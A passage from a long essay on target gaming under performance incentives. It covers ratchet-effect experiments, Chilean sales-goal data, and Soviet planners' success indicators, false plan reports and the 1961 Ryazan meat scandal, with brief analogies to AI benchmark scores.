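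The results with competition apply less well to governments. A developer can ignore a leaderboard, but it can't choose a different regulator without leaving the country's market, and a state that pays for a model's development may face no competing customers. These relationships look more like the version of the experiment without competition, in which able workers held back.

The results also do not show that competition reduces target gaming in general, because participants could understate what they were able to do but not overstate it. Competition removed a reason to understate, but none of these experiments tested the pressure to overstate that comes with competing for rank.

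### Stakes, horizons and a single output

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and paid little. The fivefold rise in pay in China suggests that small stakes mainly slow down learning. The short horizon is a more serious limitation, because a higher target can hurt a real manager for many years. At the rates in the earlier example of Weitzman's ratchet, less than half of the total loss falls in the first year, so a two-period experiment leaves out most of the reason to hold back.

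Two-period experiments also overstate the ratchet effect, because the second period is certain to come. *The ratchet effect and the probability of proceeding to the next stage* (Morita and Mori, 2024) found that participants held back less when the next stage might not happen. *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect* (Wei, 2020) showed that telling workers they would later move to another job also reduced the effect. This supports the argument in *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* (Ickes and Samuelson, 1987) that regular transfers, such as those in Soviet enterprises, can be worth the loss of experience with a particular job.

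The best evidence on long horizons and real salaries comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. About 65 per cent of its salespeople's pay depended on performance, mostly on monthly sales relative to a goal. In roughly half of the sales units, supervisors set the goals at their discretion, and some raised them much more than others did after good months. In August 2016 the company moved these units to a formula it already used elsewhere. The change weakened the ratchet for some salespeople and strengthened it for others, and Bojilov and colleagues compared how their sales changed.

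Weakening the ratchet by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a supervisor and the average, raised sales by 19 per cent. Moving from no ratchet to a mild one reduced sales about twice as much as moving from an average one to a strong one. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing the ratchet would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent. They treat this as an upper limit, since no company can credibly promise never to look at past results. Salespeople adjusted at once, whatever their education, unlike the slow learners in the Chinese experiment. But they had worked under such goals for years, and their firm had few competitors for their labour, a situation in which Charness and colleagues would expect a large effect.

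The new formula was itself a ratchet. It set each goal at the sum of 25 per cent of last month's sales, 15 and 10 per cent of sales in the two months before that, and 50 per cent of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to one, so every extra crate sold eventually added a total of one crate to later goals. Under the formula, daily sales were about 12 per cent lower once a salesperson had reached 90 per cent of the month's goal, and 27 per cent lower beyond 120 per cent. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as salespeople holding back. A 2017 company document on negotiations with a union supports this interpretation, as the union's leaders describe the company's way of setting goals as a "brake on sales". But part of the slowdown could also have come from the commission, which stopped rising at 125 per cent of the goal, or from customers who ordered less because they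 had already stocked up.

The laboratory tasks also had only one output. Cardella and Depew chose an envelope task partly because the quality of the work hardly varies, and the experimenter counted every envelope. Participants couldn't sacrifice quality for quantity, put finished goods aside for a bad month as Soviet directors did, or report work they hadn't done.

Brahm and Poblete ran an earlier field experiment at CCU in 2013 that gives some idea of what happens with two outputs. They raised the sales goal for one type of drink and lowered it for another. Salespeople whose supervisors didn't ratchet moved their effort to the drink with the lower goal, where it now earned them more. Those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly did the opposite and sold less of that drink. The experiment measured sales of one drink relative to the other, so it can't show how much the company lost overall.

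## What Soviet managers and the Soviet press reported

The salespeople at CCU could only choose which drink to promote, while a Soviet director could also change the goods, hide spare capacity or report one month's output in another month. Until researchers gained access to Soviet archives in the 1990s, outsiders learned about these methods mainly from people who had left the country and from complaints in Soviet newspapers.

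### Emigrants and newspapers

Joseph Berliner interviewed emigrants who knew Soviet industry in the 1930s and 1940s, and published the results in a 1952 article and a 1957 book, *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. The emigrants described managers who hoarded labour and materials, rushed to finish work before the reporting date and made whatever was easiest instead of what customers needed. Factories also relied heavily on *tolkachi*, "pushers", who obtained scarce supplies through personal contacts.

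Later, Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson talked to former statistical staff, and Susan Linz, in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, used the Soviet Interview Project, a survey of former Soviet citizens whose data appear in Millar (1984). Emigrants had less to fear from speaking openly than people still in their jobs. But Harrison points out that the authorities let only low-level staff leave, and that these people often knew of the relevant events second-hand. For example, a foreman could describe the last week of the month on the shop floor, but may never have seen the report the director signed.

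Newspapers covered the higher levels, and often named the factory or ministry and gave quantities. Western economists used these reports to study the figures by which superiors judged managers, which Nove (1958) called "success indicators" in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. But censors read every article before publication, and officials released criticism when it suited current policy.

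Nove himself had warned in 1956 against reading too much into such complaints, in a passage that *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) quotes at length. He wrote that a burst of criticism might mean that an industry was doing badly, or that the leadership had started a campaign to improve it or wanted to discredit the minister. He had seen door handles come off in Soviet hotels, but thought it would be a mistake to conclude that Soviet locomotives were defective too, because "door handles have no priority".

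Nutter and colleagues thought this warning slightly too strong. Complaints about many different products tended to appear at the same time, when industry was struggling to meet its output targets, as in late 1956 and early 1957, shortly before the government abandoned its five-year plan. They concluded that factories under pressure let quality slip to keep output up. They may well be right, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that is missing its targets also has more reason to print articles blaming factories. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had called for severe punishment of those who neglected quality in July 1955.

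Bad goods also had causes other than targets. By the time the first five-year plan began, a Soviet commission had found that galoshes lasted half as long as in 1913 and that boxes of matches were 15 per cent short. When a shoemaker complained in *Pravda* in January 1957 about soles that came off within weeks, officials at one shoe factory admitted the poor quality but blamed their raw materials. The most useful cases are therefore those where the fault matches the unit of the target.

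### Tonnes, roubles and tonne-kilometres

Glass is the clearest of these examples because when the planners changed the unit, the fault changed too. Grossman (1960) traced the history in *Soviet Statistics of Physical Output of Industrial Commodities*. In the early 1930s the planners set targets for all kinds of glass in tonnes. They already measured the raw materials by weight, so they could easily calculate how much of each a plant needed. Factories responded by making the thickest sheets and heaviest tumblers they could. A tonne of glass covers about 200 square metres at a thickness of two millimetres but only 100 at four, so the country ran short of windows while the factories used up scarce alkali.

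On 2 April 1934 the government switched to measuring output in square metres for window glass and in number of pieces for glassware. Window glass then became thinner and thinner, averaging about two millimetres by the 1950s. Around a third of the flat glass sent to building sites arrived broken. The target was not the only cause. Factories had struggled to master a new continuous process, which also made the early sheets thick, and careless handling caused some of the later breakages.

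Other products lost quality in ways that tonnage figures did not show. Soap makers replaced fat with cheap fillers, and the average fatty acid content of soap fell from about 85 per cent before the revolution to 40 per cent in 1930. A tonne of coal held 12 per cent less heat in 1955 than in 1913, largely because mines were digging more lignite, a cheap, low-grade coal. But not every product got worse. Nutter and colleagues found that output of the better grades of Portland cement grew faster than output of the poorer ones.

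A ministry with a target in total tonnes could also choose which goods to make. Bulganin complained that the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes but had fallen short by 155,000 tonnes on special steel sections, 85,000 on rolled wire and 25,000 on rolled wheels. It must therefore have made about 438,000 tonnes more than planned of everything else. The special sections were already in short supply, and factories waiting for them had little use for extra tonnes of other shapes. An average benchmark score has the same weakness, since a developer can raise it by improving on the easier questions without making progress on the harder ones.

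Output targets set in roubles gave managers a reason to use expensive materials. Suppose a clothing factory must produce coats worth 6,000 roubles. Each coat takes 20 roubles' worth of work, and the cloth costs either 40 or 80 roubles. With the cheaper cloth, the factory has to sew 100 coats. With the more expensive cloth, it has to sew only 60, which takes 40 per cent less work. The planner sees the same total either way, because gross output includes the cost of the cloth.

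*Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) describes how producers also raised their rouble totals, without changing any prices, by shifting output towards goods whose official prices were high for the effort involved. It reports more open pressure in the defence industry, where suppliers exaggerated their costs, refused to let buyers check them and put off signing contracts until they got better terms.

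In transport, the usual unit was the tonne-kilometre, the weight carried multiplied by the distance. Ten tonnes carried 300 kilometres count as much as 100 tonnes carried 30. A transport manager who was behind plan therefore gained by taking heavy goods on long trips, and had no reason to look for a nearer supplier. It is harder to establish how often managers acted on this incentive than that it existed, because a long journey can be sensible and the tonne-kilometre total doesn't show whether it was.

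### The nail factory

In the most famous story about Soviet planning, a nail factory made huge quantities of tiny nails when its target was a number of nails, then made a few enormous ones when the planners switched the target to weight.

Part of this comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a state-approved satirical magazine. It shows a single gigantic nail hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs it, and the manager replies that this doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its plan all at once. Several accounts date the cartoon to 1954, though others place it later.

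*Newsweek* printed the version with two targets in 1957 as a true story about a factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. According to the magazine, the manager first made only small nails and then only large ones, and never made medium nails because neither target rewarded them. But the passage doesn't name the manager or give any dates or output figures to check.

The giant nail is therefore satire, and the report about the Kuibyshev factory is unconfirmed, though it could be true. The cartoon may even have exaggerated a real case, since it covers only the half of the story about weight. Glass is a better example to cite because the exact date of the change of unit is known and the effects are documented.

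### Spare parts and new models

*Pravda* reported in January 1957 that a shortage of parts such as drive shafts and piston rings was seriously delaying repairs to farm machinery. Making piston rings would have added little to a tractor factory's output, whether measured in tonnes or roubles. Suppliers also sent parts in bulk without matching them, so repair stations received pistons of one size and sleeves of another. These parts could count as output even if they left farms with tractors they couldn't use.

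New products were a similar nuisance if they counted for less in the units the plan used. A factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its target was in tonnes. Changing models could also disrupt production for a while, and a manager might miss several monthly bonuses before seeing any benefit.

Rouble targets could have the opposite effect, because planners based the price of a new product on the costs its producer reported. Berliner used the term "simulated" innovation for changes that were of no use to the customer.

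If this was common, official figures should have exaggerated growth most in industries whose products changed often. Harrison and Kim's comparison of Soviet figures with estimates by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) fits that prediction. From 1951 to 1987, machinery output grew by 11.2 per cent a year in the official figures and 5.6 per cent in the CIA's estimate. Over 36 years, those rates produce a 46-fold and a sevenfold increase. For fuels, where producers have much less room to claim a new model, the two growth rates were almost the same, at 5.6 and 5.5 per cent. The CIA also had difficulty measuring quality, but if it had generally underestimated Soviet industry, that would not explain why the gap was so much larger for machinery.

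### Hidden reserves and the end of the month

Berliner's interviewees said that managers hid plant capacity, labour and materials. Managers did this partly because they feared the ratchet, but constant shortages would have made such reserves useful even if targets had never risen.

Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a month with full supplies, but only 102 in months when it receives 85 per cent of its steel. With a target of 100, it earns the bonus every month. If the planner learned its full capacity and raised the target to 115, the factory would miss the target whenever steel ran short. To get managers to stop hiding capacity, the planner would therefore have had to make sure the factory received all its steel every month.

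Storming has the same two explanations. A bonus for the monthly total gives managers a reason to rush at the end, because a machine finished a day late doesn't count toward it. But factories also rushed because materials or orders had arrived late. The Chelyabinsk builders finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, when an even pace would have meant about 8 per cent. A gap that large leaves little doubt that they stormed, but we can't tell from it how much of the storming on-time deliveries of bricks and pipes would have prevented.

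During the rush at the end of a month, a manager is tempted to put off maintenance, use up stocks and accept work that an inspector would normally reject. The next month then begins with tired workers and empty storerooms, which makes another late rush more likely.

### Small deceptions and large ones

Berliner's interviewees said that "taking a figure out of the air" was a great crime and that managers rarely risked it. But managers frequently decided to "prolong the day", or the month, by counting output from the start of the next period in the current report.

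The line is less sharp in practice, because borrowing output from the next month leaves that month short. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units a month but makes only 97 in May. It counts the first three units made in June and reports 100. If it makes 97 again in June, it has to borrow six from July, and if this continues, it is borrowing 18 by the end of October. One good month early on would make up the shortfall, but if the target is always slightly too high, the small deception grows into a large one, even though the manager never decides to commit a serious fraud.

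Later interviews, reviewed by Harrison, gave much the same picture. Shenfield and Hanson concluded that *pripiski* were widespread but generally not large. A former ministry official told them that no serious person falsified reports, because somebody was always checking. Nearly all of Linz's respondents knew about false reports but said the falsified amounts were marginal. Paul Gregory, writing at the end of the Soviet period, thought the authorities tolerated small deceptions but not large ones.

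The way the state collected its statistics makes this believable. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, observed that superiors often judged people by the output those people reported, though strict penalties and various checks limited false reporting. Factories had to report within a few days of the end of the period, and the statistical authorities could check a report's timeliness more easily than its accuracy. A small adjustment could easily go undetected, but a factory that reported a trainload of steel it hadn't made would leave a customer without a delivery.

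Different interviewers heard the same account decades apart, which is some evidence for it. But they may all have missed the same people. A large fraud that succeeded probably involved senior officials, who could not emigrate, and anyone who had got away with one had good reason not to mention it. Linz's accountants did not report the same familiarity with false figures as her other respondents. This is puzzling because they worked closest to the books and should have known the most, but they also had the most to lose by admitting it.

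Harrison quotes a less reassuring account from a Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989. The official described *pripiski* as a system that had survived decades of monitoring and said that criminal punishment was rare. The authorities pursued petty targets, meaning individual enterprises, and were less forceful with more important culprits. If that is right, the risk of punishment for a large deception depended on the rank of the people behind it, and emigrants from the lower ranks would naturally have thought the risk greater than their superiors did.

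None of this testimony shows how common the practices were. "Frequently" might mean every month or twice a year, and the interviewees were not a random sample of managers. Newspapers reported failures without saying how many factories had behaved properly. They occasionally gave a rate, as when *Pravda* reported that inspectors had rejected 28 per cent of one model of tractor from the Stalingrad plant in the first nine months of 1956. But that figure measures defects, which may result from bad castings as easily as from a manager trying to meet the plan.

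In 1956 Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. If managers exaggerated output by about the same percentage every year, he argued, Soviet output figures would be too high but the growth rate would still be roughly right. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 104. If managers add 5 per cent in both years, reported growth is also 4 per cent. If they add 5 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, reported growth is about 9 per cent. Grossman complained that the law occupied an "unmerited throne", and suspected that managers cheated more when plans were more ambitious. At the time, nobody had the year-by-year figures on fraud needed to settle the question.

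## What the archives show about false plan reports

Some of the missing figures became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, in the files of Soviet courts and Communist Party investigators. Harrison used these records to build two datasets on *pripiski*. Both contain only detected frauds, so they are better evidence of how managers cheated than of how many did.

### Trials and party investigations

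One dataset comes from prosecutions that followed a secret decree of July 1946, which demanded a tougher line on false reporting. The courts held 160 trials in nine months, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics described 59 of them to Moscow, usually in a few lines. The smaller republics described most of their trials, but Russia described only about a quarter of its 121 and may have picked the most serious or complicated.

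The other dataset runs from 1943 to 1962. Most managers were party members, and the courts could try them only after the party had investigated and expelled them. By the late 1950s the party's control commission in Moscow received more than 10,000 petitions a year and took up about 1,000. Harrison found 101 investigations of false plan reports in its files. Investigators upheld the allegations in 88 of them and rejected them in 13. Nobody knows how the commission chose its cases. The files are also incomplete, since they lack some cases that the commission described to a party congress in 1961.

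The provinces closest to Moscow, home to a fifth of the population, account for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. Harrison suggests that managers near the capital had connections that kept them out of court. An earlier draft also said that people thousands of kilometres away had little reason to write to Moscow about local wrongdoing. The number of cases from a region is therefore a poor guide to how much fraud occurred there.

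The average fraud amounted to 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. Most records don't give a percentage, so these averages come from only 10 and 29 cases respectively. The medians are lower, at 22 and 16 per cent, because a few very large frauds raise the averages. The average party case lasted seven or eight months and cost the state nearly 1.7 million roubles, at a time when the average monthly wage rose from about 570 to 1,000 roubles.

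Managers who lied rarely claimed outstanding results. In the 16 party cases that include the false figure, the lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. The rewards for beating the plan were generous, but a higher claim would also have raised the next target. A planner who looked for suspiciously good results would have missed most of these managers.

### Hidden reserves and borrowed output

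Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager covered the shortfall.

| Type of fraud | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, per cent of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3 |
| Borrowing from the next period | 21 | 0% | 7 |
| Bad, unfinished or invented goods | 15 | 20% | 17 |
| Joint schemes of seller and buyer | 23 | 96% | 18 |
| Unclassified | 31 | 19% | 8 |

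The cases add up to more than 88 because some managers combined several methods. The last column adjusts for how long each fraud lasted, so hiding a 20 per cent shortfall for six months counts as 10 per cent. Each row's figure in that column is based on one to twelve cases.

Meeting a target from hidden reserves counted as fraud, even though the goods existed, because producers also had productivity targets. If a farm harvests 240 tonnes of cotton from 120 hectares but declares only 100 hectares, its reported yield is 2.4 tonnes per hectare instead of 2. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan hid land in 1958, and a building-materials factory near Moscow hired more workers than its plan allowed. In all five cases of hidden reserves, an insider had exposed the manager for other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism. Berliner's interviewees described hidden reserves as routine, so five cases in twenty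 years must be a tiny fraction of the total.

Borrowing from the next month was mainly an industrial practice. Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, a centre of war production in the Urals, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan. It did not do so until 15 September, and at the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to make. A provincial party secretary told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment on 2 October but did not reach its September target until 15 October. It reported no output for the first half of October.

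Judging by these dates, the factory was producing a full month's planned output every month, but two weeks late. The delay wasn't growing, which helps to explain how small deceptions could go on for a long time. This one was probably exposed because the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew they hadn't earned it, began to grumble.

A factory that borrowed output needed its customer to keep quiet. The customer had some reason to, since it wanted to stay on good terms with its supplier and expected delivery within weeks. But if the customer's own target suddenly rose, it might refuse to wait.

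These cases also make the evidence on storming harder to interpret. When a factory reports most of a month's output in the last ten days, its workers may have rushed, or its manager may have counted goods from the following month. The reports look the same either way, and Harrison wonders whether managers invented storming to cover up this practice.

### Unfinished flats and bad meat

At least some of the December rush in Chelyabinsk's housing programme was fictitious. In the last days of 1960, the city's party and government leaders accepted 36 unfinished blocks of flats, totalling 50,000 square metres. The blocks lacked plaster, running water, floors and heating, and some had no roof. Much the same had happened in the two previous years, and repairs cost 16 million roubles for the new housing of 1958 and 11 million for that of 1959. Four of six new kindergartens closed or never opened.

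Harrison treats this as a different kind of fraud from the tank factory's, because nobody intended to finish the work. The people who should have rejected the buildings also had a stake in the result. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised to end the housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and the city's leaders had to show progress. The city executive illegally cut its own 1959 target, still failed to meet it properly, and shared out a million-rouble bonus for meeting it. When residents protested and the press took up the story, the provincial party defended those responsible. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a benchmark operator that gains from the high scores it certifies.

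In 1960 officials in Kalinin province counted nearly 20 tonnes of inedible meat towards the state's purchases. They hoped to protect themselves by selling much of it back to the farms it had come from.

### Selling potatoes that did not exist

In a joint scheme, the buyer was a full partner and the goods might not exist. The clearest example comes from Ovruch, a rural district in western Ukraine. By 1 November 1960, the region was 147,000 tonnes short of the 607,000 tonnes of potatoes it was supposed to send to the industrial east. Ukraine's government decided to let farms meet the plan with storage certificates, which were promises to deliver in the spring. On 12 November, Ovruch's leaders and farm managers drew up certificates for 2,000 tonnes.

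The state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne, or 680,000 roubles in total. By spring the promised potatoes were gone. The agreement required farms that failed to deliver to buy back the missing potatoes at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne, so the farms paid 1.4 million roubles. In effect, they had taken a winter loan of 680,000 roubles at a cost of 720,000.

On paper, the farms had met their plan, and the procurement office had bought 2,000 tonnes of potatoes and sold them at the usual margin. An inspector can catch a lone cheat by comparing the seller's records with the buyer's, but here the two sets agreed. The only warning signs were the farms' shrinking bank balances and the lack of potatoes in eastern Ukraine.

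Other schemes used real goods and counted them twice. In December 1958 officials in Krasny Kholm, a district in Kalinin province, told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The agents came back with a tonne and a half, which the farms sold to the state at a loss. In 1960 one Leningrad brewery bought 1.7 million roubles' worth of malt from another and sold a similar quantity back, and both counted the sales. They also falsely counted some unfinished malt. According to Harrison, the false accounting added only one or two per cent to their quarterly results, but it took each brewery just past 100 per cent of its plan.

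Farms lost money on these schemes, which seem to have helped people's careers more than their personal finances. Local party and government leaders had a particular interest in the schemes because their superiors judged them by the results of the farms and factories in their area, so exposing a shortfall would have hurt them too. These leaders also had authority over everyone whose help a scheme needed. In Krasny Kholm, the agricultural inspectorate advised farm accountants not to obstruct the cash payments, and the consumer cooperatives gave the buyers travel passes. Of the 454 people whom Harrison counts as accused in the party cases, 85 were local party or government officials and 38 worked for buyers.

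### How the schemes grew

Managers were cheating long before 1943. Harrison mentions party files from the 1930s on a fish trust and on falsified analyses of pig iron, and Gregory and Harrison found Stalin's letters full of concern about "paper fulfillment". But too few early cases are known to compare them with those from later decades.

The number of cases in the party dataset peaked three times, during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowing from the next period. Between 1947 and 1952, investigators also found hidden reserves, simple frauds and the first joint schemes. By the late 1950s, joint schemes had replaced the other types.

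The peaks could reflect either more fraud or more investigation. Harrison argues that fraud increased. A crackdown should catch many small offences, which would reduce the average loss per case. But in years with more cases the average loss was larger, by more than 10 per cent for each extra case. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had paid too little attention to warnings about false reports in agriculture.

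The second argument is weaker than it looks because Harrison dates each case by when the fraud took place. The Ovruch case counts towards 1960, but the investigation must have continued into the spring of 1961, after a national scandal about false reports had broken out. Some of the 1960 peak could therefore come from investigators looking back at earlier frauds. They may also have pursued the biggest frauds first, which would raise the average loss. The change in the type of scheme is harder to explain this way.

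Harrison suspects that managers copied each other. Steady growth in the 1950s also made ambitious claims more believable, and there were fewer sudden shortages that might expose false ones.

### The Ryazan meat affair

*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct the scandal of 1961. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, and chose Ryazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow, to lead the way. Ryazan's plan for 1959 was 51,000 tonnes of meat. Its party conference pledged 75,000, but a few days later an official from Moscow came to ask for 150,000, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. The provincial party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. In December 1959 the province announced that it had produced 150,000 tonnes, when it had actually produced about 60,000.

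Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming province whose leader was competing for first place in meat.

| Meat in 1959, tonnes | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deliveries | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought in to fill the plan | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Livestock counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Transactions without new meat | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Ryazan's agents bought meat in neighbouring provinces and even in Moscow's shops, at a cost of 237 million roubles. This was legal but did not add to the country's meat supply. The rules also allowed farms to count thin cattle towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Officials counted some of these animals twice and invented others. In the riskiest method, shops and cooperatives received meat for the public but sold it back to farms, which delivered it to the state again using fake receipts. Together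 the three methods account for 87,500 tonnes, nearly all of the gap between the true figure and the claimed one.

The campaign also reduced what the province could produce later, because farms slaughtered young cattle they needed for their herds. The farms ended up almost 350 million roubles in debt. Larionov nevertheless pledged 200,000 tonnes for 1960.

Khrushchev had trusted Ryazan partly because its milk production had apparently tripled between 1953 and 1958. Officials later admitted that they had falsified milk figures too. This earlier fraud had helped lead to a target that the province couldn't meet honestly.

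Several people noticed signs of the fraud. In October 1959, Russia's statistical office became suspicious when Ryazan reported about 26,000 tonnes in under ten days. It sent two officials to investigate but recalled them after Larionov complained. The following April, a procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev that farms and village shops had exchanged papers recording meat that nobody could find. The district's party secretary assembled 43 people, 13 of whom spoke against Evtiukhin, and collected more than 60 signatures denying the charge. Evtiukhin backed down. The fraud did not become too large to hide until that summer, and Larionov killed himself in September, just before Moscow was due to dismiss him.

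Gorlizki attributes the difference between the provinces to trust. Larionov promoted and protected his district secretaries. Of his 18 close allies in 1956, 15 still had the same posts in 1960. The five districts with the most transactions without new meat were all run by long-standing allies and accounted for 38 per cent of the provincial total. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, bullied his subordinates and replaced 40 of 42 district secretaries in 1954 and 1955 alone, which left few people there willing to risk a serious fraud for him.

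Pressure from above was evidently not enough to produce fraud on Ryazan's scale. In Kirov, Pcheliakov pledged 180,000 tonnes for 1960, yet the province's false receipts came to less than 900 tonnes in the first half of that year. Two provinces are too few to prove the point, however, especially as Ryazan had made the more extravagant promise in 1959.

### How much went undetected

Former Soviet officials and managers had told interviewers that large frauds were rare because they were dangerous. They may still be right about the rarity. The files contain frauds of half the plan or more, but 88 proven cases in twenty years is very few for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Their claim about the danger is more doubtful, because Ryazan's leaders silenced critics for over a year, and in normal times the party usually let offenders off with a reprimand or a transfer.

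Small frauds are almost absent from the files. Of the 39 cases with a known percentage, Harrison found only five below 4 per cent of the plan. To estimate how many small frauds went undetected, Harrison borrowed a ratio from research on scientists, 2 per cent of whom admitted fabricating data and 34 per cent lesser misconduct. If 95 of every 100 detected plan frauds were major and five were minor, and investigators detected one in three major frauds, there would have been 285 major frauds for every 100 frauds detected. At 17 minor frauds for each major one, there would also have been about 4,800 minor frauds, of which investigators would have found about one in a thousand. The files could easily omit almost all frauds, but nobody knows whether either ratio held for Soviet managers.

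Harrison also uses the size of the rings to look for fraud that went undetected. Someone cheating alone has nobody to confirm the story, while a large ring is more likely to include someone who betrays the others. Medium-sized rings should therefore be the hardest to catch and the rarest in the files. In the trials, Harrison counts 37 cases with one or two defendants, six with three to five, and five with six or more.

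The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The numbers above cover only 48 of the 59 trials. If the other eleven had three to five defendants, the gap in the middle would disappear. The party cases show hardly any gap, with 39 rings of one or two people, 34 of three to five, and 14 larger ones. Harrison's statistical test rejects a log-normal distribution, a smooth curve with a single peak, in both datasets, but so many groups of one or two would fit a smooth curve badly in any case. Ryazan is also a counterexample, since hundreds of people kept its secret for months.

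Some kinds of gaming hardly appear in the fraud files. Harrison's earlier classification found an inflated price in only one of the 88 party cases. But producers constantly pushed their prices up, and Harrison and Kim report that even Stalin's Politburo expected builders to use up part of any budget increase through higher costs. Investigators pursued clear lies, and a generous cost estimate was rarely a clear lie.

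### Was the cheating equal?

Nove's law of equal cheating fits some false-reporting schemes better than others. A factory that always counts the next two weeks' output in its monthly report overstates production in the first month, but after that it reports about as much as it makes, so growth rates are hardly affected. Likewise, inflation would leave the order of models in an AI ranking unchanged if every developer's score rose by the same amount.

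Joint schemes were much less regular. Ryazan exaggerated its meat production by 90,000 tonnes, about 1 per cent of the 8 million tonnes the whole country delivered in a year, and other provinces were cheating at the same time. Grossman had suspected that more ambitious plans led to more cheating, and evidence from the meat campaign supports this. But Harrison found no obvious economic cause for the waves of fraud as a whole.

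Planners were supposed to subtract false output from the results once they knew about it. Official meat production for 1960 and 1961 was slightly lower than for 1959, so the statisticians had not just carried the boom into the figures for those years. Harrison concludes that false reporting probably distorted long-run growth rates little, but that figures for individual years could be wrong by unknown amounts. Soviet statisticians never revised their data after publication, so any false output they missed at the time is still in the official series.

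## How Soviet planners responded and what came of it

Soviet statisticians did not revise the old figures, but leaders tried repeatedly to change how managers behaved. They prosecuted people for false reports, replaced the indicators in the plan, promised some plants stable targets and sent in inspectors who could refuse bad goods. They often changed several things at once and judged the results by the same reports that managers had learned to manipulate, so it is rarely possible to say exactly what any one measure achieved.

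### Punishing false reports

In the secret decree of July 1946, the government called false plan reports a crime against the state and criticized prosecutors and judges for their leniency. The courts complied, convicting 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, according to Harrison. Most went to prison and four received death sentences. When judges gave a suspended sentence or forced labour at the offender's usual workplace, the central government appealed.

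By Stalin's standards this was a tiny campaign. Even in Russia, prosecutors never brought more than about 40 cases a month. A drive against bribery that began the same year sent more than 5,000 people to prison or camps in 1947, and in 1948 the courts jailed over 300,000 for stealing state property. The campaign was also short. In June 1947 Russia's justice minister asked to stop sending monthly reports because there were hardly any new cases, and none involved an offence committed after the decree.

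That could mean the trials had frightened managers into honesty, or that prosecutors had stopped looking. Party investigators found new frauds from 1947 onwards, including the first in which sellers and buyers colluded, so any deterrent effect was brief.

Harrison also used the trial records to work out what made a sentence longer. Each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence in a case, and about a year to the longest one, which Harrison treats as the ringleader's. Doubling the distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average. Ringleaders tried in Russia got nearly two years less than those in other republics. The size of the fraud had a much less consistent effect.

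Punishing conspiracy made sense because collusion kept frauds hidden. But a heavier penalty for larger rings also gives their members more reason to stay silent once they are involved. The estimate of the extra prison time is shaky because only ten of the trial records give the fraud as a share of the plan. Larger rings may have committed larger frauds, in which case some of the extra time was for the fraud rather than the conspiracy.

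Outside these campaigns, the party dealt with offenders itself. In four out of five proven cases between 1943 and 1962, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post. The authorities considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the money lost, the number of people involved or the type of fraud.

If investigators discovered one fraud in 50, a manager who cheated would have had one chance in 350 of even a possible prosecution, while a manager who honestly reported 99 per cent of plan was sure to lose the bonus. Harrison cites research on crime that found the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Soviet managers faced severe punishment in a few unpredictable months and very little the rest of the time.

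Superiors were lenient for several reasons. Competent managers were scarce, and after the Great Terror of the 1930s Stalin knew how much damage it did to destroy them. Superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal gain or to get the job done. Sometimes the plan itself was impossible, and it was easier to overlook a lie than to admit the mistake. Ryazan lied about fulfilling its plan and also slaughtered many of its animals. Harrison argues, perhaps rightly, that the lies did less harm than honest fulfilment would have done, because the province would have had to slaughter still more.

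The Ryazan affair led to the other crackdown. In May 1961 the government made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with the ten-year maximum that courts had used after the war. Many regional officials were reprimanded and a few went on trial. There are no case files for later years to compare with the earlier ones, but people who had worked in Soviet ministries and statistical offices still described *pripiski* as widespread in the 1980s, so the decree at least didn't end the practice.

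To catch more frauds, the authorities needed insiders to report them. Almost every manager had broken some rule, but superiors often kept the evidence in reserve as a hold over their subordinates. Nicholas Lampert's studies, which Harrison summarizes, found that Soviet whistle-blowers got little reward and frequently suffered retaliation. They usually complained about their own bosses, who were close by, to authorities who were far away. Aleksei Evtiukhin had this problem when he wrote to Khrushchev about Ryazan's missing meat. A law of June 1947 made it a crime not to report theft of state property, which the historian James Heinzen takes as an official admission that people were unwilling to inform.

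Planners could also have made the bonus smaller. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of about 2,600 companies worldwide. Accounting fraud had affected 6.6 per cent of companies that paid senior executives a fixed salary, 10.5 per cent of those where up to half of executives' pay depended on performance, and 15.5 per cent of those where more than half did. Soviet directors would have been in the high-risk group. Companies with high performance pay may differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that bonuses cause fraud.

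### New indicators

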